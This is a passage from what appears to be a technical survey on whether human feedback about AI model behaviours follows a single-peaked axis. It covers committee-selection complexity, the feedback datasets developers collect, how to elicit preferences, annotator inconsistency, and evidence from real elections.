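A few behaviours may also not fit the axis. Elkind and colleagues give the example of voters who reject one tax rate on principle because it is the status quo. Some annotators might similarly reject a refusal to answer, wherever their favourite behaviour lies on the axis. If the rankings are complete, finding the smallest set of behaviours to remove so that the rest fit one axis takes about m³n steps for m behaviours and n annotators, or 125 million steps for 50 behaviours and 1,000 annotators.

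Behaviours that don't fit the axis can still be on the committee. We can try each way of including or excluding them, and fill the remaining places from the behaviours on the axis. For CC, the dynamic program still works if we raise each annotator's scores to at least their score for the best member already chosen. For PAV, we can use the linear program with weights that account for the chosen members each annotator already approves of, as Avramidis and colleagues do. Ten exceptional behaviours require at most 1,024 runs under either rule.

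Finding the exceptions is harder with approval ballots. Finding the fewest annotators to remove so that the remaining ballots fit one axis is NP-hard, and so is finding the fewest behaviours. Both problems stay hard even if everyone approves exactly two behaviours. If we draw each behaviour as a point and each annotator as a link between two points, the task is to remove the fewest links or points that break the network into separate chains.

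A third way to restore an axis is to merge blocks of behaviours. Suppose a developer drafts several wordings of each of the six political answers, and all the annotators care more about substance than wording. Each annotator then ranks all the wordings of one answer next to each other, though their preferences among those wordings may follow no pattern. If we treat each answer as a single block, the profile may have an axis. We can find the smallest possible limit on block size in about nm³ steps, then compute CC exactly by moving along the axis one block at a time and trying every selection within each block. The number of selections grows from eight for a block of three wordings to about a million for a block of 20. Elkind and colleagues list no such result for PAV. The method also requires every annotator to keep the blocks together, so one person who cares more about tone than substance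 can rule it out.

We could also measure how far a profile is from being single-peaked by counting the swaps of neighbouring behaviours needed to make every ranking fit one axis. Finding the axis that requires the fewest swaps is NP-hard. If the developer already has an axis in mind, such as the one from saying nothing to open advocacy, we can find both the number of swaps and the fewest annotators or behaviours to remove in polynomial time.

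Relaxing the condition for all annotators is more likely to make the problem hard again than making exceptions for a few. CC is NP-hard if each annotator's preferences may have up to three peaks along the axis. It is also NP-hard if the annotators can be ordered so that the preference between any two behaviours switches at most three times along the order.

The table shows the complexity of computing an exact committee once we know the structure. A dash means the condition applies to rankings, which PAV doesn't use.

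| Structure | CC | PAV |
|---|---|---|
| One axis | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Voter interval | Polynomial | Polynomial (proved in 2026) |
| Single-crossing | Polynomial | – |
| Overlapping or nested intervals on a line | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Circle | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Tree | NP-hard; polynomial for rankings if the tree has few end points | NP-hard |
| Group-separable | NP-hard | – |
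| Two groups with different axes | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Two dimensions, approval by distance | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Two or more dimensions, rankings by distance | Open as of 2022 | – |
| One axis, except for a fixed number of annotators | Polynomial | No result listed |
| One axis, except for a fixed number of behaviours | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| One axis after merging blocks of limited size | Polynomial | No result listed |
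| Up to three peaks for each annotator | NP-hard | – |

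## What human feedback records, and whether an axis can be read from it

The algorithms for exact committee selection need a complete profile, in which every annotator has judged every behaviour on the same list. Developers rarely collect such a profile. Most feedback consists of quick judgements about a few responses to one prompt, and the next prompt has new responses and often different annotators.

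### What developers collect

The comparisons that developers use to train reward models are the furthest from a complete profile. In HH, Anthropic's dataset for training a helpful and harmless assistant, 115 annotators made about 169,000 choices between responses, with one annotator for each prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that PRISM, a dataset of scores from 1,500 people, also has one annotator for each prompt. A single ballot always fits some axis, and a single comparison fits every axis because the chosen response could be the annotator's favourite. So if we take each prompt separately, these data can neither reveal an axis nor rule one out.

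A developer could train a model to predict how each annotator would judge a common list of responses, but any axis in the predictions might come from the model. Suppose the model places annotators and responses on a line and predicts that each annotator prefers closer responses. Its predictions will be single-peaked even if the annotators' actual preferences are not.

Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment, a dataset with more overlap. Annotators chose their favourite of four responses, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Their separate survey of 15,000 people had much more overlap, since each participant saw 20 of 60 prompts and about 5,000 people judged each one. Three of the four responses to each prompt were curated by hand. Two of these expressed opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning, and one was balanced.

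These three responses have a natural order, but the survey recorded only favourites. On an axis with three behaviours, single-peakedness rules out only rankings that put the middle behaviour last, and someone's first choice doesn't show which of the other two they like least. More generally, any behaviour can be someone's favourite on any axis, so a profile of favourites is consistent with every axis. Such a profile also makes committee selection trivial. If we treat each favourite as the only behaviour its annotator approves, then AV, CC and PAV all select the k behaviours chosen most often.

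The way developers generate responses also limits which axis they could find. Zhang and colleagues had models write responses independently, in sets of four. On average, 15% of the sets included a response that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that put economic and physical security first. When they instead asked a model for four responses with diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. If nearly all the responses come from one end of an axis, annotators can't show how they feel about the other end.

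OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study that collected complete rankings, but only of short lists. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts whose best answer is a matter of opinion. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released data from this study in *CoVal*, covering 986 prompts with an average of about 17 participants per prompt.

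CoVal also contains about 15,000 criteria for good responses. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and they could add their own. The ratings give a ranking with ties, and their signs separate what a participant wants from what they don't, so they could serve as ballots for either CC or PAV. The criteria that participants added are harder to use, because only the participant who wrote each one rated it.

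For each prompt, Hitzig and colleagues then selected something like a committee of up to four criteria that had high average ratings and didn't conflict with or repeat each other. Like AV, this procedure doesn't reserve a place for a minority, and they note that the selected criteria often reflect the dominant perspectives among the participants.

OpenAI used the study to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Researchers and a reasoning model inferred possible changes from the rankings and from participants' explanations. Participants did not vote on these changes, so the study provides ballots over responses and criteria for particular prompts, but not over the Model Spec's rules.

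Projects that invite the public to help write an AI's constitution collect votes directly on rules. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, members of the public voted on proposed statements through Polis, an online platform where participants write statements and vote on each other's. The statements form a single shared list, which can be very long. One Polis debate, on Austrian climate law, had over 1,000 comments (Springham, Elkind and colleagues, 2025, *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information*). *Proportionality from Low-Dimensional Approval Data* (Huang, Kehne and Yang, 2026) notes that such platforms show each participant only a small subset of the statements, so most entries in the profile are missing.

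| Source | What each person reports | Options per list | People per list | How much each person judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Choice between two responses | 2 | 1 | Not known |
| PRISM | Score for each response | Up to 4 | 1 | Median of 6 conversations |
| OpenAI's study, rankings | Complete ranking, with optional flags for unacceptable responses | 4 | About 17 | 5 to 20 prompts |
| OpenAI's study, criteria | Ratings from −10 to 10 | 6, plus any the person adds | About 17; 1 for added criteria | 5 to 20 prompts |
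| Community Alignment | Favourite response | 4 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | Median of 26 conversations |
| Survey by Zhang and colleagues | Favourite response | 4 | About 5,000 | 20 of 60 prompts |
| Votes on statements | Approval or disapproval | Can exceed 1,000 | All participants, in part | A small part of the list |

The datasets thus have either short lists that people judged in full or long lists that people judged in part. With the short lists, a developer can test for an axis one prompt at a time but cannot directly combine the results, because each prompt has its own responses. Combining them would require labels that apply across prompts. Zhang and colleagues used such labels in their survey, scoring each curated response 0, 0.5 or 1 on a scale of values.

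### Getting approvals from rankings

PAV requires the set of behaviours each annotator approves, and comparisons don't show this. Someone who prefers c to e may approve both, neither, or only c. Even a complete ranking doesn't show how far down the list the annotator approves.

The cut-off can decide the result. In the political example, one annotator ranks the six answers f, e, d, c, b, a and approves only f. PAV selects {b,c,d} with 11.5 points, ahead of {b,d,e} with 11. If the annotator also approved their second choice, e, then {b,d,e} would score 12 and win. The annotator's ranking is the same in both cases, so a developer who had only rankings could not tell which committee PAV should select.

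If the rankings are single-peaked, the approvals will satisfy candidate interval no matter how many of their top choices each annotator approves, because those choices always form an unbroken run along the axis. So a developer can test for an axis using rankings alone, but needs the approvals to compute the PAV winner.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies which options a society should permit. To test their rules on real approval ballots, Dong and colleagues used data from OpenAI's CoVal study, in which participants could flag responses as unacceptable when they ranked them. They counted a flagged response as disapproved and every other response as approved. They left out participants who gave no personal ranking and dropped every prompt for which nobody disapproved of any response. This produced 319 elections with four responses each.

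Flagging was optional, so a participant who ignored the question counts as approving all four responses. This may help explain why approval is so common. In 175 of the 319 elections, at least one response has everyone's approval, and any committee that includes it gets the highest possible score under approval-based CC. If participants had marked the responses they liked, the same opinions might have produced ballots with far fewer approvals.

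Three flags can be enough to rule out any axis. Someone who flags only one of four responses approves the other three, and these form an unbroken run only if the flagged response is at an end of the axis. An axis has only two ends, so none fits if three participants each flag a different response and nothing else.

Some participants' approvals also contradict their rankings. For example, someone might rank four responses in the order A, B, C, D but flag only B, which leaves A, C and D approved. The ranking fits the axis A, B, C, D, but the approved set {A, C, D} does not. To run rules that use both rankings and approvals, Dong and colleagues adjusted the rankings to match the approvals. In this example, A, C and D would become tied, with B below them. The adjustment is reasonable for their purpose, but it discards the participant's preference for B over C and D. A developer looking for an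 axis would have to decide whether to rely on the ranking or the approvals.

### Testing for an axis when ballots have gaps

With complete ballots, a computer can find an axis quickly. When judgements are missing, it must determine whether the gaps can be filled so that one axis fits everyone. Fitzsimmons and Lackner (2019) show in *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* that the difficulty of this task depends on which judgements are missing.

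If the developer already has an axis in mind, it is easy to test whether the ballots fit it. Suppose the axis runs alphabetically from a to f, and an annotator has told us only that they prefer a to c and f to d. If their full ranking were single-peaked on this axis, the first preference would place their favourite to the left of c and the second would place it to the right of d. No behaviour is in both places, so no way of completing the ranking makes it single-peaked on this axis. Fitzsimmons and Lackner prove that a ballot fits a given axis unless it contains a conflict of this kind or an ordinary valley. Checking every set of four behaviours on every ballot takes on the order of m⁴n steps for m behaviours and n annotators.

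Finding an unknown axis is NP-complete, which means that the problem is NP-hard but a proposed solution is quick to check. This holds even if every ballot contains only two comparisons. The proof uses the Betweenness problem, which asks whether we can put some objects in order so that certain objects lie between certain others. To force b to lie between a and c, we add two annotators:

- One prefers both a and b to c. This prevents c from lying between a and b.
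- The other prefers both b and c to a. This prevents a from lying between b and c.

Since one of the three must lie between the other two, it has to be b. An axis therefore exists exactly when the Betweenness problem has a solution, and that problem is NP-complete.

The same ballots could arise from votes on statements. If a participant has seen only a, b and c and approves only a and b, then c can't lie between them on the axis. Testing whether any axis fits the ballots is therefore NP-complete even when each participant votes on only three statements from a long list. Treating unseen statements as disapproved would make the test easy but could give the wrong answer. If someone approves the first and third statements on an axis and has not seen the second, counting the second as disapproved would create a gap in their approvals that may not exist.

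Some kinds of incomplete ballot are much easier to handle:

| What each annotator reports | Finding an axis |
|---|---|
| Complete ranking without ties | mn steps |
| Ranking of the whole list with ties | m²n steps, or mn if the profile includes a complete ranking |
| Top choices in order, with the rest unranked | m²n steps |
| Ranking, possibly with ties, of only some behaviours, and nothing about the others | NP-complete, but m³n steps if the profile includes a complete ranking |
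| Any set of consistent comparisons | NP-complete, even if the profile includes a complete ranking |

The fourth row covers votes on statements. If one participant ranks the whole list without ties, the test for everyone else takes polynomial time. For 50 statements (m) and 1,000 participants (n), m³n is 125 million. If that participant's own ranking doesn't fit the axis, the test will fail even when an axis fits everyone else, so it would be wise to try it with several people's rankings in turn.

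NP-completeness is no obstacle for the datasets with short lists. Four responses have only 12 different axes, ignoring mirror images, and a computer can check them all. The real problem with short or sparse ballots is that a profile may fit some axis, once we fill in the gaps, only because people told us so little. If each person makes just one comparison, every profile fits.

### Asking fewer questions once the axis is known

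An axis makes it cheaper to collect complete rankings. Conitzer (2009), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, gives a procedure that finds an annotator's full ranking of m behaviours with at most

m − 2 + ⌈log₂ m⌉

comparisons, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. It first finds the annotator's favourite by repeatedly comparing two neighbours near the middle of the remaining stretch of the axis. If the annotator prefers the right-hand neighbour, the favourite must be that behaviour or one further right. The next choice must then be next to the favourite, on its left or its right, so one comparison settles it. The procedure continues outwards in the same way.

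Suppose an annotator ranks the six answers in the order d, c, e, b, a, f. The procedure compares c with d, e with f, and d with e, which shows that d is the favourite. It then compares c with e, b with e, b with f, and a with f. These seven comparisons determine the whole ranking.

For 50 behaviours, Conitzer's procedure needs at most 54 comparisons. Without an axis, any method needs at least 215 in the worst case, because it has to distinguish between 50! possible rankings. If we know only the order of the behaviours along the axis, we can't do much better than Conitzer's procedure. An axis with m behaviours allows 2^(m−1) rankings, and distinguishing between them can take m − 1 yes-or-no answers, which is 49 here.

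Conitzer shows that a developer who doesn't know the axis but has one annotator's complete ranking can find any other annotator's with at most 4m − 6 comparisons, where m is the number of behaviours. That is 194 for 50 behaviours, although the average in his simulations was about 3m. If we know each behaviour's position on a number line, and people rank behaviours strictly by distance from their own position, about 2 log₂ m comparisons are enough, or at most 12 for 50 behaviours. Each comparison shows which side of the midpoint between two behaviours the annotator is on. However, ranking by distance is a stronger assumption than single-peakedness.

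All these savings rely on people's preferences having the assumed structure. Conitzer gives an example with eight candidates in the order 1 to 8. A voter prefers candidates further to the left, but is friends with candidate 5 and so ranks them 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, 6, 7, 8. The procedure first compares 4 with 5. Since the voter prefers 5, it places their favourite on the right and ends with the ranking 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 6, 7, 8, in which the voter's actual favourite is fifth.

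The developer can catch such errors by asking the annotator to compare each pair of neighbours in the inferred ranking, which takes another m − 1 comparisons. For 50 behaviours the total is 103, less than half of 215. If any answer contradicts the ranking, the developer can instead sort the behaviours without assuming an axis.

Conitzer also considers requiring everyone to submit a single-peaked ranking. This would rule out majority cycles, but he calls its merits debatable because it forces people with other preferences to misreport them. It would also make the data useless as evidence for an axis, because every ranking would be single-peaked whatever the annotator thinks. The same is true of rankings produced by his procedure without the extra comparisons.

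If the axis is known, a developer can find a voter's approval ballot by asking about ranges of behaviours. *Multiwinner Voting with Spatial Preferences under Incomplete Information* (Springham, Elkind and colleagues, 2026) uses questions such as whether a voter would reject every project more economically focused than a given one. Each answer narrows down where the voter's run of approved behaviours starts or ends. For m behaviours, two binary searches find the whole ballot with at most 2⌈log₂(m + 1)⌉ questions, which is 20 when m is 1,000. The developer could then compute the exact PAV or CC winner.

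They need even fewer questions if a fair committee is enough. They aim for EJR+, a strong form of justified representation. It requires that whenever at least ℓ/k of the annotators all approve some behaviour that the committee leaves out, at least one of them approves ℓ or more committee members. The method guesses a committee from an estimated distribution of preferences, then asks every annotator about a small set of behaviours that includes the guess. If no group could be large enough to have a valid complaint, it accepts the committee. Otherwise it collects every annotator's full ballot and uses the ballots to compute a fair committee. The result always satisfies EJR+, provided that the annotators' preferences have the assumed form. With enough annotators and a single axis, the average number of questions per annotator grows only with the logarithm of k, however long the list of behaviours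 is.

Range questions can badly misrepresent someone whose preferences don't follow the axis. The annotator who approves a (declining to discuss the matter) and f (arguing for one side) but nothing in between would set no limit in either direction, because they approve both ends of the axis. The method would record them as approving all six answers, including the four they reject. Annotators also need to understand the axis to answer such questions, and someone has to place every behaviour on it beforehand.

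### Asking about two behaviours at a time

A less demanding approach is to show people two behaviours and ask whether they approve of each. This resembles the standard comparison task, but it records whether a person approves of both behaviours or neither. Huang and colleagues study how many pairs a developer needs to ask about when approvals satisfy the candidate interval condition. Different people can judge different pairs, so nobody has to see the whole list.

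If the axis is known, a developer can find a committee that satisfies EJR+ by asking about a number of pairs proportional to m, the number of behaviours. If the axis is unknown and the developer must choose all the pairs in advance, the number of pairs has to grow with m². That many is also enough, because the answers determine a common order of the behaviours. There are 1,225 pairs in total for 50 behaviours and 499,500 for 1,000.

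Their algorithm for finding the order from these answers is computationally inefficient, whereas with complete ballots the order can be found in polynomial time. Breaking the ballots into pairs therefore saves annotators effort but makes the developer's computation harder. On a list of 1,000 statements, getting reliable figures for every pair would also take a very large number of participants.

EJR+ does not require the committee to be a PAV or CC winner, and finding a winner can take more information. Suppose the axis is a, b, c, and compare two profiles:

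- One annotator approves {a,b,c} and another approves {b}.
- One annotator approves {a,b} and another approves {b,c}.

In each profile, a and c have one approval each and b has two. Exactly one annotator approves both a and b, and exactly one approves both b and c, so asking about neighbouring pairs can't distinguish the profiles. Yet the committee {a,c} satisfies only one annotator in the first profile, with a PAV score of 1.5, and both in the second, with a score of 2.

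Asking about every pair does provide enough information once we know the axis. Number the behaviours along it, and let N(i, j) be the number of annotators who approve both i and j, or the number who approve i if the two are the same. The number of annotators whose approved run starts exactly at i and ends exactly at j is

N(i, j) − N(i − 1, j) − N(i, j + 1) + N(i − 1, j + 1),

where any term that refers to a behaviour beyond the end of the axis is zero. We start with everyone whose run covers i to j, subtract those whose run extends further left and those whose run extends further right, and add back those we subtracted twice. In the political example, five annotators approve both c and d. Four of them also approve e and none approves b, so exactly one annotator has the ballot {c,d}.

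A developer could therefore reconstruct how many annotators hold each ballot and compute the exact PAV or CC winner. But if different people judge different pairs, the counts are only estimates, so the committee would be optimal for an estimated profile. Sampling errors could also produce negative counts.

### When people give different answers to the same question

All these methods assume that people have stable preferences to report. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. The researchers looked for cases where the same annotator had judged nearly the same thing more than once.

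In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 such pairs of judgements, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 points once and 54 another time. The researchers suggest that people often have no real preference about a greeting, but may form one about a contested question on the spot, based on whatever seems most relevant. The same person might see a neutral answer as balanced one day and evasive the next.

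In PluriHarms, annotators judged three pairs of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of 281 such judgements, and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. One person rated a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

These rates don't translate directly into errors on ballots. Someone who scores everything 15 points higher one day than the next still gives the same ranking, and their approvals change only for behaviours near their cut-off. Reversals between two prompts are more relevant. Ghafouri and colleagues chose four pairs in which they judged one prompt to be clearly more harmful than the other, and in 8% of cases annotators rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. Behaviours that differ only slightly, such as c and d in the political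 example, might well switch order more often.

Even a low error rate makes an exact axis unlikely in a large sample. Suppose everyone's true preferences fit one axis, but each annotator independently has a 5% chance of submitting a ranking that doesn't. With 17 annotators, about the average for a prompt in CoVal, the chance that every ranking fits that axis is 0.95^17, or 42%. With 1,000 annotators, it is about 5 in 10^23. If the error rate were 1%, the chance would be 84% with 17 annotators and about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000.

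A small mistake can stop a ranking from being single-peaked. An annotator whose true ranking of the six answers is a, b, c, d, e, f could accidentally swap two neighbours in five ways. Four of these swaps create a valley, and only swapping a and b leaves the ranking single-peaked.

One such ballot can rule out every axis, however many other people took part. For example, if some annotators rank b last among the answers b, d and f, and others rank f last, one careless ballot that ranks d last makes the profile fail the last-place test.

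Errors can also change the axis without destroying it. In the political example, four annotators approve {c,d,e} and one approves {c,d}. If one of the four forgets to tick d, their ballot becomes {c,e}. An axis still exists, but it must now place c, the balanced account, between d, the slight lean, and e, the clear opinion. If another of the four forgets to tick c, their ballot becomes {d,e}, and no axis fits all the ballots.

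For large samples, a failed exact test is weak evidence that people's true preferences don't follow an axis. It is more informative to measure how far the profile is from fitting one and compare that distance with how often people contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend including a small set of repeated items to check consistency. They note that widely used feedback datasets mostly lack them, so developers usually can't tell how many of the misfits are mistakes.

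Removing inconsistent annotators to clean the data also shifts the results. In PluriHarms, annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the rest. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen for it in advance. If the annotators whose ballots don't fit an axis also tend to be more permissive, setting them aside would make the committee stricter as well as easier to compute.

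## Evidence on whether preferences over model behaviour follow one axis

A shared axis is most likely when behaviours differ mainly in how much they have of one quality. Conitzer gives the example of voters who care mostly about how close candidates are to them on the left–right spectrum. Their preferences are likely to be single-peaked, but this is less likely if they also care how friendly a candidate seems. Many choices about model behaviour are also about degree, such as how long, cautious or warm a response is, or how open it is about an opinion. People may well want a middle amount of each. Someone who wants a one-paragraph answer will probably prefer two paragraphs to ten.

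### Qualities that come in degrees

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how several such qualities relate to people's choices. They invited 530 people who had taken part in PRISM to talk with four models without knowing which was which. When participants chose between the four replies to their opening message, each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of choosing a reply by 1.57. A language model also scored the models' responses from 1 to 10 on four traits. After adjusting for length, each extra point for specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher on a 100-point scale, compared with 2.3 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for acting like a friend instead of a tool. Opinionatedness had no detectable effect on ratings, although more opinionated models were slightly more likely to be participants' first choice.

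These results don't show whether people want a middle amount, because the analysis assumes that each extra point has the same effect. Opinionatedness could show no effect on ratings for at least three reasons: people may not care about it, most may want a moderate amount, or some may want more and others less. An axis from reticent to outspoken could exist in all three cases. The study also can't show when a reply becomes too long, because the replies were short. The average first reply ranged from 262 to 355 characters, depending on the model.

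If everyone always wanted more of a quality, their preferences would be single-peaked, with every peak at the same end. But everyone would rank the behaviours in the same order, so a committee would have no disagreement to represent.

A better experiment would vary one quality and keep everything else the same. Researchers could write five versions of an answer that differ only in length, ask people to rank them, and count how many rankings place some version below both a shorter and a longer one. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) develops a related test for surveys that ask for a number on a scale. Each respondent makes choices under various constraints, and the test checks whether preferences that decline away from one ideal answer could explain all of that respondent's choices. A single unconstrained answer reveals little, because any number could be somebody's ideal.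 If every respondent passed such a test for length, the profile would be single-peaked with length as the axis.

### Preferring both ends to the middle

A compromise can have the drawbacks of both alternatives. Someone might be happy with either a frank political opinion or a refusal to discuss politics, but dislike a hedged answer because it takes time to read and tells them nothing. Similarly, a person who asks how to do a risky repair may be safer with full instructions, or with none, than with half of them.

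Peters and Lackner, in *Preferences Single-Peaked on a Circle*, suggest using a circle for one-dimensional decisions where some people have extremist preferences. This works for someone who approves only a (declining to discuss the matter) and f (arguing for one side only), as in the earlier example, but not for someone whose two favourites are a and e (stating a clear opinion), because f separates them in one direction around the circle and b, c and d separate them in the other.

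People may also care about several qualities at once. Hitzig and colleagues mention three conflicts in the CoVal criteria: whether to take a stance or stay balanced, whether to be warm or direct, and whether to refuse or engage. Each of these choices could be an axis, but a single response often involves more than one.

One CoVal prompt, for example, is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Three of the criteria with positive average ratings favour different responses: avoiding moral or religious commentary unless the user requests it, including relevant Islamic context, and assessing the effects on gender equality. One annotator might want the religious context but not the discussion of equality, and another might want the reverse. Ordering responses by how much commentary they contain cannot capture that difference.

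Such examples show that two-peaked and many-sided preferences are reasonable, but not how common they are. Positive ratings for two conflicting criteria may also come from two different people.

### Elections and surveys

Researchers have looked for an axis in rankings from many other settings and have rarely found one. Escoffier and colleagues examined PrefLib, a public library of preference data, which then held 315 files of complete rankings without ties. They excluded unsuitable files, such as those with only three or four candidates or very few voters, which left 25. In 20 of these, 7 to 9 judges ranked 14 to 30 figure skaters. None of the 20 was single-peaked on an axis, although 14 were single-peaked on a tree.

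Three of the other five files, on T-shirt designs, kinds of sushi and influences on students' performance, also fit no axis. The sushi survey was the least structured. It contained 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds, and the only network that fit all the rankings was one linking every pair. The last two files, which contain students' rankings of university courses, fit a star because every student had the same favourite.

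The skating results suggest that when a list is long, small differences of opinion can be enough to rule out an axis, even with fewer than ten judges who largely agree. Escoffier and colleagues suggest that some skaters are objectively better than others and that the judges' rankings are imperfect observations of one true ranking, which would explain why the judges largely agree.

In a larger study, *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2023) built 6,000 elections, each with 15 candidates and 30 voters, from sources such as sports results, music charts and country statistics. A "voter" here might be one week's ranking of tennis players or one measure of quality of life, so most of the data are not people's stated preferences. Only 79 of the elections (1.3%) were single-peaked.

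Most of the other elections were not close to single-peaked. Boehmer and Schaar had to remove more than 18 of the 30 voters to make an election single-peaked in about three quarters of cases. Removing 10 of the 15 candidates was not enough in over 40% of the elections. Yet 86% of the elections had a candidate who beat every other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote, so the existence of such a winner is very weak evidence that preferences follow one axis.

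The few single-peaked elections were also unusual. All but two came from weekly rankings of martial arts fighters, where all the voters in an election ranked 89% of pairs the same way on average. Boehmer and Schaar found that single-peaked elections generally had little disagreement, with the voters' favourites close together on the axis. Exact committee selection is easy for such a profile, but there is little reason to choose a committee when the voters want much the same thing.

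Voters in political elections disagree more. *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations* (Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier, 2013) studied two sets of ballots from the 2002 Irish general election. According to Boehmer and Schaar, each set had nine candidates and more than 10,000 voters, and no single axis fit even 5% of the voters in either. For every voter's ranking to fit at least one axis, one set needed more than 36 axes and the other more than 263.

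If voters ranked nine candidates at random, an axis chosen in advance would fit about 0.07% of them, because it fits only 256 of the 362,880 possible rankings. An axis that fits even 2% or 3% of voters therefore reflects some structure, though far too little for an exact algorithm that requires every voter to fit. Sui and colleagues found that preferences in both elections were nearly single-peaked in two dimensions. This is a weaker condition than fitting one axis, and it does not make computation easy in the way that one axis does.

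Even when there are few options, preferences may not follow one axis if there are many voters. Boehmer and Schaar report that Mattei tested elections with three or four candidates, drawn from Netflix film ratings, and found that only 0.03% were single-peaked. With thousands of voters, each of three films is likely to be somebody's least favourite, which rules out a single axis. Elkind and colleagues mention a study by Przedmojski (2016) that found some datasets close to single-peaked, although these typically had few options.

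Discussion may bring a group closer to a common axis. Christian List and colleagues (2013) compared people's rankings before and after Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of citizens receives balanced information and discusses an issue. The share of participants whose rankings fit one axis tended to be larger after the discussions, especially on issues that had been less prominent. People can come to agree on what an issue is about without agreeing on what to do. Annotators usually work alone, so their feedback may fit one axis less closely than their views would after a discussion.

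### How to test rankings of model responses

A search of recent preprints found no published test of whether people's rankings of model responses are single-peaked. CoVal would allow one, because about 17 participants ranked the same four responses to each prompt. Four responses have 12 possible axes, and each axis allows 8 of the 24 possible rankings. For each prompt, a researcher could count the participants whose rankings fit each axis and record the highest count.

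The count needs a baseline, because the best of 12 axes will fit some rankings by luck. If 17 participants ranked the responses at random, each axis would fit five or six of the rankings on average. A given axis would have about a 0.19% chance of fitting 12 or more, so the chance that at least one of the 12 axes does so is at most about 2%. If all 986 prompts in CoVal had 17 participants, we would expect this to happen by luck on at most about 22 prompts. A much larger number would show that the rankings have some structure.

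That structure might just reflect agreement about which responses are good. If all 17 participants submitted the same ranking, four of the 12 axes would fit everyone, and the data would not favour any one of them. A second baseline should therefore assume that participants share one ranking and depart from it at random. The Mallows model does this by giving lower probability to rankings that take more swaps of neighbouring responses to reach from the shared one. A researcher could fit the model to the rankings for each prompt, simulate many groups of 17, and check whether the real participants fit an axis better than the simulated ones.

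The evidence would be more convincing if the researcher chose the axis before looking at the rankings. Hitzig and colleagues had a model describe different views of the ideal answer and write responses that simulated those views, then picked four responses at random for each prompt. Independent raters could order the four by how far each takes a stance, for example. The researcher would then test one axis instead of taking the best of 12, so fewer participants would need to fit it. If rankings were random, 10 or more of 17 participants would fit a given axis only 2.7% of the time.

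Four responses are too few to usefully test whether preferences fit a circle. A circle of four allows 16 of the 24 possible rankings, so it would fit, on average, more than 11 of 17 participants who ranked at random. With six responses, a circle allows only 96 of 720 rankings, or 13%, and an axis allows 4.4%.

For any preference structure, the result to report is the share of participants who fit it, because even people with single-peaked preferences make mistakes. In PRISM-X, participants rated and ranked the same four models after each set of conversations, and the two methods gave the same favourite only 69% of the time.

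### Disagreement and models of individual taste

Until someone runs such a test, the evidence from AI feedback is indirect. The amount of disagreement alone shows little about whether preferences follow one axis. Hitzig and colleagues used participants' criteria to score new responses. The scores predicted an individual's choice between two responses a little over 60% of the time, and which of two responses ranked higher in the crowd's average ranking about 75% of the time. Individuals were harder to predict than the crowd, as we would expect if they disagree or make mistakes.

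But people can disagree completely and still have rankings that fit the same axis. If half the participants rank four responses a, b, c, d and the other half rank them d, c, b, a, the group splits evenly on every pair of responses, yet both rankings fit the axis a, b, c, d. The skating judges broadly agreed with each other, but their rankings did not fit a single axis.

One of the personalised models in PRISM-X represents each user as a weighted mixture of a fixed number of shared components. Kirk and colleagues chose that number themselves, so it does not measure how many dimensions people's preferences have. Participants preferred the personalised model's first reply in 31.8% of trials, only slightly more often than that of a model trained on everyone's feedback together (28.5%, where chance would be 25%). Differences between people may be small, or the method may have captured only some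 of them.

Even a model with a single component does not imply an axis. Suppose annotator i gives response x the score

q(x) + wᵢ f(x),

where q(x) is a quality that everyone values equally, f(x) is how opinionated the response is, and wᵢ is how much the annotator likes opinions. The table shows three responses and three annotators, with everyone taking a point off the hedged answer because it is tedious to read.

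| Response | q | f | w = −2 | w = 0.25 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedges | −1 | 1 | −3 | −0.75 | 1 |
| Frank | 0 | 2 | −4 | 0.5 | 4 |

The annotator with w = −2 likes the frank answer least, the one with w = 0.25 likes the hedged answer least, and the one with w = 2 likes the refusal least. Because each of the three responses is ranked last by someone, the rankings are not single-peaked on any axis, even though the annotators differ only in w. The rankings are still single-crossing, because the difference between any two responses' scores changes at a constant rate as w increases, so the preference between them can switch only once. The Chamberlin–Courant rule is therefore still easy to compute.

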